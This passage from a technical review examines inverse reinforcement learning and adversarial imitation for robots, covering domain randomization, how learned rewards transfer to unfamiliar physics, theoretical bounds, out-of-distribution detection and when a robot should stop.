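Many robotics labs use a discriminator that receives no actions and randomize the learner's physics, such as friction and body mass, but they do so for a different purpose. Adversarial motion priors (AMP) add a style reward from a discriminator to a hand-written task reward, such as one for walking at a commanded speed. The discriminator compares the robot's state transitions with reference motion, using features such as joint angles, joint speeds and foot positions.

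The style reward can mislead the robot under unfamiliar physics, for instance by penalizing a cautious gait on ice. The task reward limits this effect because it still rewards the robot for moving as commanded. A working AMP controller is therefore weak evidence that its discriminator alone could train a new policy.

By contrast, the discriminator in Lee and colleagues' adversarial dynamics priors (ADP) receives momentum and contact features, along with the commanded velocity and the robot's error in following it. After a push, the momentum and contact features deviated from the reference data by up to 6.0 times their usual amount, and half of that rise came within 20 milliseconds. The deviation in joint angles and speeds peaked at 4.3 times its usual amount and took 160 milliseconds to reach half its rise. This sensitivity lets the reward respond sooner to a push, but it should also make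 changes in friction or mass easier for the discriminator to detect.

The main test pushed a simulated humanoid from four directions, changing its velocity by 3 metres per second. The table includes versions of ADP without some of its inputs.

| Method | Stayed upright | Recovery time | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 10.5 s | 2.89 m/s |
| Dynamics features matched without a discriminator | 14.1% | 9.7 s | 2.68 m/s |
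| AMP | 73.4% | 4.8 s | 1.30 m/s |
| ADP | 91.4% | 2.5 s | 0.84 m/s |
| ADP without contact forces | 82.0% | 3.3 s | 1.06 m/s |
| ADP without momentum | 45.3% | 6.7 s | 1.92 m/s |
| ADP without contact timing | 30.5% | 8.8 s | 2.36 m/s |

Falls count towards the recovery times as fixed penalties, so the times partly repeat the first column. The advantage in push strength is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues tested pushes in steps of 16.5 newton-seconds, and ADP's 16.7% lead over AMP is exactly one step. AMP's reported threshold of 99 newton-seconds requires more than 80% success at that push, but the table lists AMP's success rate there as 73.4%.

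Without momentum or contact timing, ADP did worse than AMP. Its success rate was 28.1% when the discriminator received one time step, 49.2% with four, 91.4% with eight and 33.6% with 16. Lee and colleagues partly attribute the drop at 16 to timing differences between the full robot and the simplified model behind the reference data. This resembles the physics shortcut, since a longer window gives the discriminator more information about which model produced the motion.

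All the methods in this comparison used the same domain randomization. Lee and colleagues do not list its parameters or ranges, and they did not run a version without it, so we cannot tell from the results what randomization contributed. They also did not retrain a policy on a frozen discriminator. The comparison favours physical features for recovering from pushes, but AMP's reference motion came from the same simplified model rather than from recordings of people, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

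### Experiments that vary one factor

A controlled experiment would learn rewards with and without the state-only restriction, each with and without randomization, then retrain a policy on each of the four rewards in the same target physics. None of the experiments by Fu, Kleine Buening, Chae, Luo, Lee, Lu and Tompson, or Gui and Doshi does this.

Fu and colleagues tested rewards with and without the state-only restriction, without randomization. In both of their transfer tasks, the state-only reward succeeded and the unrestricted one failed. Luo and colleagues' AIRL results allow the same comparison. The state-only version had higher consistency on three robots, though only slightly on the ant, and lower consistency on Half Cheetah.

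Chae and colleagues varied the discriminator's inputs with two-sided randomization, when they removed actions from RIME's recordings, but they measured policies and not rewards.

Kleine Buening and colleagues varied the number of settings. Drawing at random from several settings raised the scores of retrained policies on Hopper and Half Cheetah but barely helped in the maze. If their AIRL baseline also used a state-only reward, this is the most direct evidence of what two-sided randomization adds to such a reward.

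Gui and Doshi's results point the same way but are harder to interpret. Their baselines included f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching the expert's distribution of states. They describe f-IRL as relying on a single training environment. TraIRL builds on a variant of f-IRL and uses two environments. In the target environment, policies trained on f-IRL's reward reached 47% of the expert's score on both Half Cheetah and the ant, compared with 63% and 87% for TraIRL. TraIRL also adds its shared encoder and uses a different measure of distance between distributions, so the second environment may not explain the gain. I2L, a method designed for mismatched dynamics that uses no shared encoder, reached 59% and 77%.

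None of these experiments uses a robot simulator to test a state-action reward learned from two-sided demonstrations and then used to train a new policy. In the three-state world, this design was the only one that worked for the expert who is penalized for R.

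## What happens when the target physics lies outside the training range?

A randomization range is a guess about the conditions in which a robot will work, and the guess can be wrong. If it is, the policy has to choose good actions under physics it wasn't trained on. The reward only has to rank outcomes correctly, as long as a new policy can be trained with it in the target or in a simulator of the target.

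### Four ways for a range to miss

- The target falls in a gap inside the range. The experts of Chae and colleagues demonstrated at 50% and 150% of normal gravity, and the robot may have to work at 100%.
- The target lies just past the edge. The GenMimic humanoid trained on ground friction between 0.4 and 1.25, and a wet tile floor may offer 0.3.
- The target differs in a parameter that nobody varied. The box-pushing arm trained with a single motor strength, and motors wear out.
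- The range is so wide that the demonstrations stop making sense in part of it. When the force in CartPole changes sign, every recorded action pushes the cart the wrong way.

A range that is too wide harms training, even if the target lies well inside it. In *ADAIL*, half the learner's CartPole episodes had a reversed force, and a tenth had a force less than a tenth as strong as the expert's, too weak for the choice of action to make much difference. The demonstrations don't show what an expert would do in those episodes. Restricting the range to clearly positive forces would remove the problem, but it would also exclude targets with a reversed force.

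### How far do policies stretch?

Chae and colleagues tested RIME, their method for imitating whichever of several experts the policy matches worst, well beyond its training values. After training each policy at 50% and 150% of normal gravity or mass, they tested it at 45 values from 10% to 230%. Of these, 21 lie within the experts' range, eight below it and 16 above.

Inside the range, RIME's worst score with varied gravity was at most 19% below its mean, compared with up to 62% for GAIL with pooled data. Chae and colleagues plotted the 24 outer values but gave no numbers for them, and the robustness they describe is in the region between the experts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy can handle physics between the experts' settings, but much weaker evidence that it can handle physics outside the training range.

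How quickly performance falls depends on the robot as much as on the method. GAIL trained at a single gravity value did well on Hopper only very close to that value, but its performance on the ant changed only mildly with gravity. With mass varied and three experts to learn from, even plain behavioral cloning on the ant had a worst score only 8% below its mean. A range of "50% to 150%" can therefore be a much harder test for one robot than for another.

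In *ADAIL*, Lu and Tompson tested a gap in the training range on Half Cheetah. They divided the ranges of friction and horizontal gravity into a grid and withheld a five-by-five block of cells from training. A policy that received the true parameters lost some performance inside the block but still worked fairly well. The network that infers the parameters from the robot's movement made larger errors there, and the policy that relied on its estimates did worse as a result.

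The withheld block also contained the expert's own setting, so the learner never produced data under the source physics. That data would have let the discriminator separate expert behaviour from signs of the source physics. Lu and Tompson argue that a discriminator blind to the physics is essential in this case, but they did not repeat the test with an ordinary discriminator.

A parameter that was not varied in training poses a different problem for a policy of this kind, because its estimator can only attribute what it measures to the parameters that were varied. It may register a worn motor as a slope. This error can be harmless if the unvaried parameter affects movement in much the same way as a varied one. A robot with weak motors accelerates much like a heavier robot with good ones, so a policy that reacts as if the body were heavy may do the right thing.

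Both experiments measure policies, so they don't show how a frozen reward would do outside the training range.

### How far does a reward from one expert carry?

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in earlier work that a reward learned from one expert cannot be guaranteed to transfer exactly, even to dynamics very close to the source, unless the learner restricts the rewards it considers. Their later Theorem 3.11 shows that the reward transfers approximately to targets close to the source, with an error that grows with the distance between the source and target dynamics.

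The argument starts from the source. Suppose the expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the learned reward. Apart from an imitation error of size at most $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma_{\mathcal R}}$, the learned reward and the true one then differ only by a shaping term of the source dynamics. That term can be as large as $D$, the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner may choose from. Under the target dynamics, it is no longer pure shaping. The part that affects behaviour has size at most $D\sin\theta_{\max}$, where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the shaping terms of the source and those of the target. The loss in the target is at most the square of the total error, divided by $2\eta$, which gives

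$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma_{\mathcal R}},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\}$$

When the target physics is close to the source, the first term is larger, and more recordings reduce it. Further away, the second term is larger, and more recordings from the source don't reduce it. Only a smaller set of allowed rewards or a closer target can.

Small angles help in this theorem, whereas large angles help in the theorem about learning from two experts. Moving between very similar physics settings is therefore safe, but demonstrating in both teaches little.

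The largest angle stays small when the transition tables are similar, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on it is loose in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99 and as many states as actions, the bound no longer restricts the angle once the tables differ by about 1%.

Suppose the demonstrations in the three-state world come only from the source physics, and in the target each action leads to the wrong state with some probability. The table shows how the loss in return grows for an agent retrained in the target on each of two misleading rewards from the earlier examples, compared with an agent trained there on the true reward. Returns include the entropy term.

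| Chance of reaching the wrong state | Loss with a potential of 5 in C | Loss with the logarithm of the expert's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (source) | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.067 | 0.003 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 100% (swapped) | 1.24 | 0.38 |

Doubling a small chance of slipping multiplies the loss by between three and four, much as the squared sine in the bound suggests. The loss rises smoothly, with no sudden change at the edge of any range. The potential of 5 is five times as large as the one contained in the logarithm of the expert's policy, and for small slips it causes roughly 20 times the loss, which reflects the factor $D^2$. In the swapped world, the best achievable return is 1.24, and the agent with the larger shaping term loses nearly all of it.

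### What do several settings leave uncovered?

If the expert demonstrates in several settings, distance from any one of them matters less. Villin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.7 that, for any target dynamics $T$, the loss after $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations is at most of order

$$\frac{d_*\,d_U}{n\,m} + g_\perp(T)\,B^2$$

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the one from their guarantee for the demonstrated settings, and it shrinks as the recordings accumulate. The second is a bias that stays however many demonstrations the expert gives in those settings. It is the product of two quantities:

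- $g_\perp(T)$ measures how strongly the best policy in the target would respond to changes in the reward that had no effect on behaviour in any demonstrated setting.
- $B$ is the largest size that the reward's weights may have.

The theorem makes the same assumptions as that guarantee. Choosing well among the available settings reduces only the first term. Reducing the bias requires changing which settings are available.

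The bias is zero if the demonstrations from all settings together determine every part of the reward that matters in the target. This condition doesn't depend on whether the target's friction or mass lies within the randomization range. In the three-state world, demonstrations under the source and swapped physics determine how C compares with B and whether R is penalized more than L. The learned reward therefore works in a slippery world, even though training never varied slipperiness.

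The same demonstrations don't determine how the agent will act in a new world where L ends the episode at once. Using the same potential of 5 in both B and C fits both experts perfectly. It adds 4.5 to the reward for both actions in A and leaves rewards of −5 in B and −4 in C. In the new world, the agent earns 4.5 for L and stops, while for R it earns 4.5 and then loses 3.6 on reaching C. It goes right less than 3% of the time, compared with 71% for the expert. More demonstrations from the two original worlds cannot correct this.

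Limiting the size of the reward helps. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the common potential can be at most 1. In the worst case, the agent then goes right half the time, and its loss falls from 1.09 to 0.10. Restricting the form of the reward, as AIRL does by making it depend only on the state, can help similarly by excluding some of the terms that cannot be identified from the demonstrations.

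Training can also fail to cover a target inside the range. Suppose a robot has to cross a ditch. With weak motors, it never reaches the edge, and with strong ones, it clears the ditch on every jump. Demonstrations at both strengths contain no state in which the robot is in the ditch, so the reward there can't be learned from them. With medium-strength motors, the robot can fall in. Villin and colleagues include changes to the reward in unreachable states, along with shaping terms, among the parts that cannot be learned from demonstrations.

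A lab with a simulator of the target can check for this problem before it collects any data. Running a random policy in each setting is enough to compute which parts of the reward that setting reveals, because those parts do not depend on what the reward is. The check can show whether there is a bias but not how large it is, since the size depends on the true reward.

### When does retraining rescue a missed range?

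If the learned reward is sound, retraining the policy on it can make up for target physics outside the training range, as it can after the swap in the three-state world. A lab that doesn't know the new physics exactly can widen the randomization range and retrain on the same reward. Either approach requires more simulator time but no new demonstrations.

Retraining cannot fix a dynamics-specific reward, because a better optimizer only reaches the wrong outcome more reliably. With the potential of 5 in C, an agent retrained in the swapped world almost always chooses the worthless state, while the expert's original policy would have chosen it 71% of the time without retraining.

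Villin and colleagues' test on 1,000 unseen dynamics shows the same pattern. The table gives the worst shortfall from the best achievable return, multiplied by 100, for the methods that learned from a single setting. The two columns differ in the kind of training set that setting came from.

| Method | Training dynamics all about equally different | Training dynamics unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
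| Cloned policy, not retrained | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Learned reward, retrained in each new world | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL's reward, retrained in each new world | 26.6 | 96.1 |

Simply copying the expert's actions gave a better worst case than learning a reward and retraining on it, but when the reward was learned from several settings, retraining did better. All of these worlds are small. With a neural network, even a reward that ranks familiar states correctly may extrapolate badly to states that only the new physics makes possible, such as a long sideways slide.

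### What guarantees exist for randomized policies?

The theory of policies trained under randomization starts from the assumption that the real system is one of the simulators in the range. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) restates and tightens a bound that Chen and colleagues published in 2022. The bound applies to uniform randomization over $M$ candidate simulators with episodes of $H$ steps, and to a policy that can use the episode's full history so far. The gap between this policy's return in the real system and the best possible return grows at most as $M^3\log(MH)$ if the simulators are clearly distinguishable, and as $\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ if they are not.

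These guarantees weaken quickly as the range widens. The reward per step is between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than $H$. Ignoring constants, either bound is below $H$ only if $M^3\log(MH) < H$. With 1,000 steps per episode, that allows at most four simulators. The 400 parameter combinations of the box-pushing project would need episodes of more than a billion steps. These are worst-case bounds, and randomized policies do far better in practice. But the bounds do support the view that a wide range reduces performance even when the target lies inside it, and they guarantee nothing when it lies outside.

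The bounds compare returns under one reward that all the simulators share, so they would also apply if the learned reward replaced the true one. But a policy that is provably close to optimal under the learned reward could still fail at the task.

### Can data from the target correct the range?

Fickinger and colleagues study an alternative to choosing the range by judgement, offline domain randomization. The lab first records transitions on the real system, with any policy that is safe to run. It then looks for the distribution of parameters that makes these recordings most likely. With a normal distribution of mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the problem is

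$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\; \sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[T_\xi(s'_i\,|\,s_i,a_i)\big]$$

and the policy then trains in simulators drawn from the fitted distribution. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the recordings accumulate, the distribution narrows to a single point at the true parameters. A target in a gap or past the edge would then no longer be a problem, because the range would move to the target. They also cite DROPO, an earlier method of this type, which fitted such a distribution and transferred better than uniform randomization on standard benchmarks.

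The proof needs several conditions, and three of them can easily fail on a robot:

- The real system must be one of the simulators. If the robot has a worn gearbox and no simulator in the family models one, there are no true parameters to find, and the fit settles on whichever simulators imitate the recordings best.
- Only the true parameters may reproduce the recorded transitions. Recordings of a slow walk in which no foot slips, for example, leave friction largely undetermined.
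- Every recorded transition must have a reasonable probability under every distribution that the method considers. A deterministic simulator with slightly wrong friction predicts a slightly different next state and rules out the recorded one, so the designer has to add noise.

The fit uses transitions but no reward, so it works the same whether the reward is hand-written or learned. A lab with a sound reward can record transitions from the target, fit the simulator to them and retrain the policy there, without new expert demonstrations. In principle, the same fit could estimate the physics behind each demonstration, which AIRL needs if its policy or shaping term takes the physics parameters as an input. But even a perfect estimate of the target physics doesn't correct a dynamics-specific reward.

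### Can the robot detect that it is out of range?

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, propose a check that takes place before the policy runs on the real machine. It requires a small set of transitions recorded in the target, and it uses several critics, which are networks that each estimate the value of an action. Their method, UARL, works as follows:

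1. Collect data in the ordinary simulator, and then in a copy with slightly randomized parameters.
2. Train the critics to be accurate on the ordinary data, and penalize them for being consistent on the randomized data. They then tend to agree about familiar physics and disagree about unfamiliar physics.
3. Measure how much the critics disagree on the recordings from the target.
4. If the disagreement is below a threshold, deploy the policy.
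5. Otherwise, widen the range, treat the earlier randomized data as familiar, fine-tune the policy and the critics, and go back to step 3.

If the disagreement never falls below the threshold, Danesh and colleagues advise stopping and revising the randomization or the target data. They tested the method on simulated robots and a four-legged robot, and report that it reliably detected unfamiliar physics.

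The theoretical support for it is weaker. According to Proposition 4.3, any difference between the target's parameters and the training parameters changes the correct values by at least an amount proportional to that difference. This cannot be true in general, because some changes, such as raising all masses and motor strengths by the same factor, leave the robot's motion and therefore the correct values unchanged. That failure is harmless because the old policy still works. The more serious risk is a parameter that nobody varied. Step 2 trains the critics to disagree about the changes the designer thought of, but it does not ensure that they will disagree about others, such as a worn gearbox.

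Disagreement between critics also fails to reveal a bad learned reward. All the critics would train on the same reward, so they could agree closely on values that are wrong for the task. A better warning would come from comparing several rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. In the three-state world, the true reward and the one with a potential of 5 produce the same behaviour under the source physics. If actions lead to the wrong state 5% of the time, the agent goes right 69% of the time under the true reward and 78% under the other, and the gap is far wider in the swapped world. Kleine Buening and colleagues already use a similar disagreement to choose where the expert should demonstrate, but not as a warning before deployment.

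### When should the robot stop?

A robot that detects unfamiliar physics in the middle of a task may not have time for retraining or new demonstrations. It can still abstain, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) proposes for large shifts in the dynamics. Unlike UARL's check, this decision happens while the robot is working, so it can also catch a change that occurs after deployment.

A robot arm can abstain by halting above a table, but a humanoid that stops in mid-stride falls over, so the designer needs a safe way to stop as well as a rule for when to do it. A rule that is too cautious would also make the robot abstain on physics gaps that a policy such as RIME's can handle.

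The learned reward is not enough to decide whether to continue or stop, even if it is correct up to a constant, because the constant can change which option looks better. The designer has to set the value of stopping separately, or record demonstrations from an expert who is free to give up.
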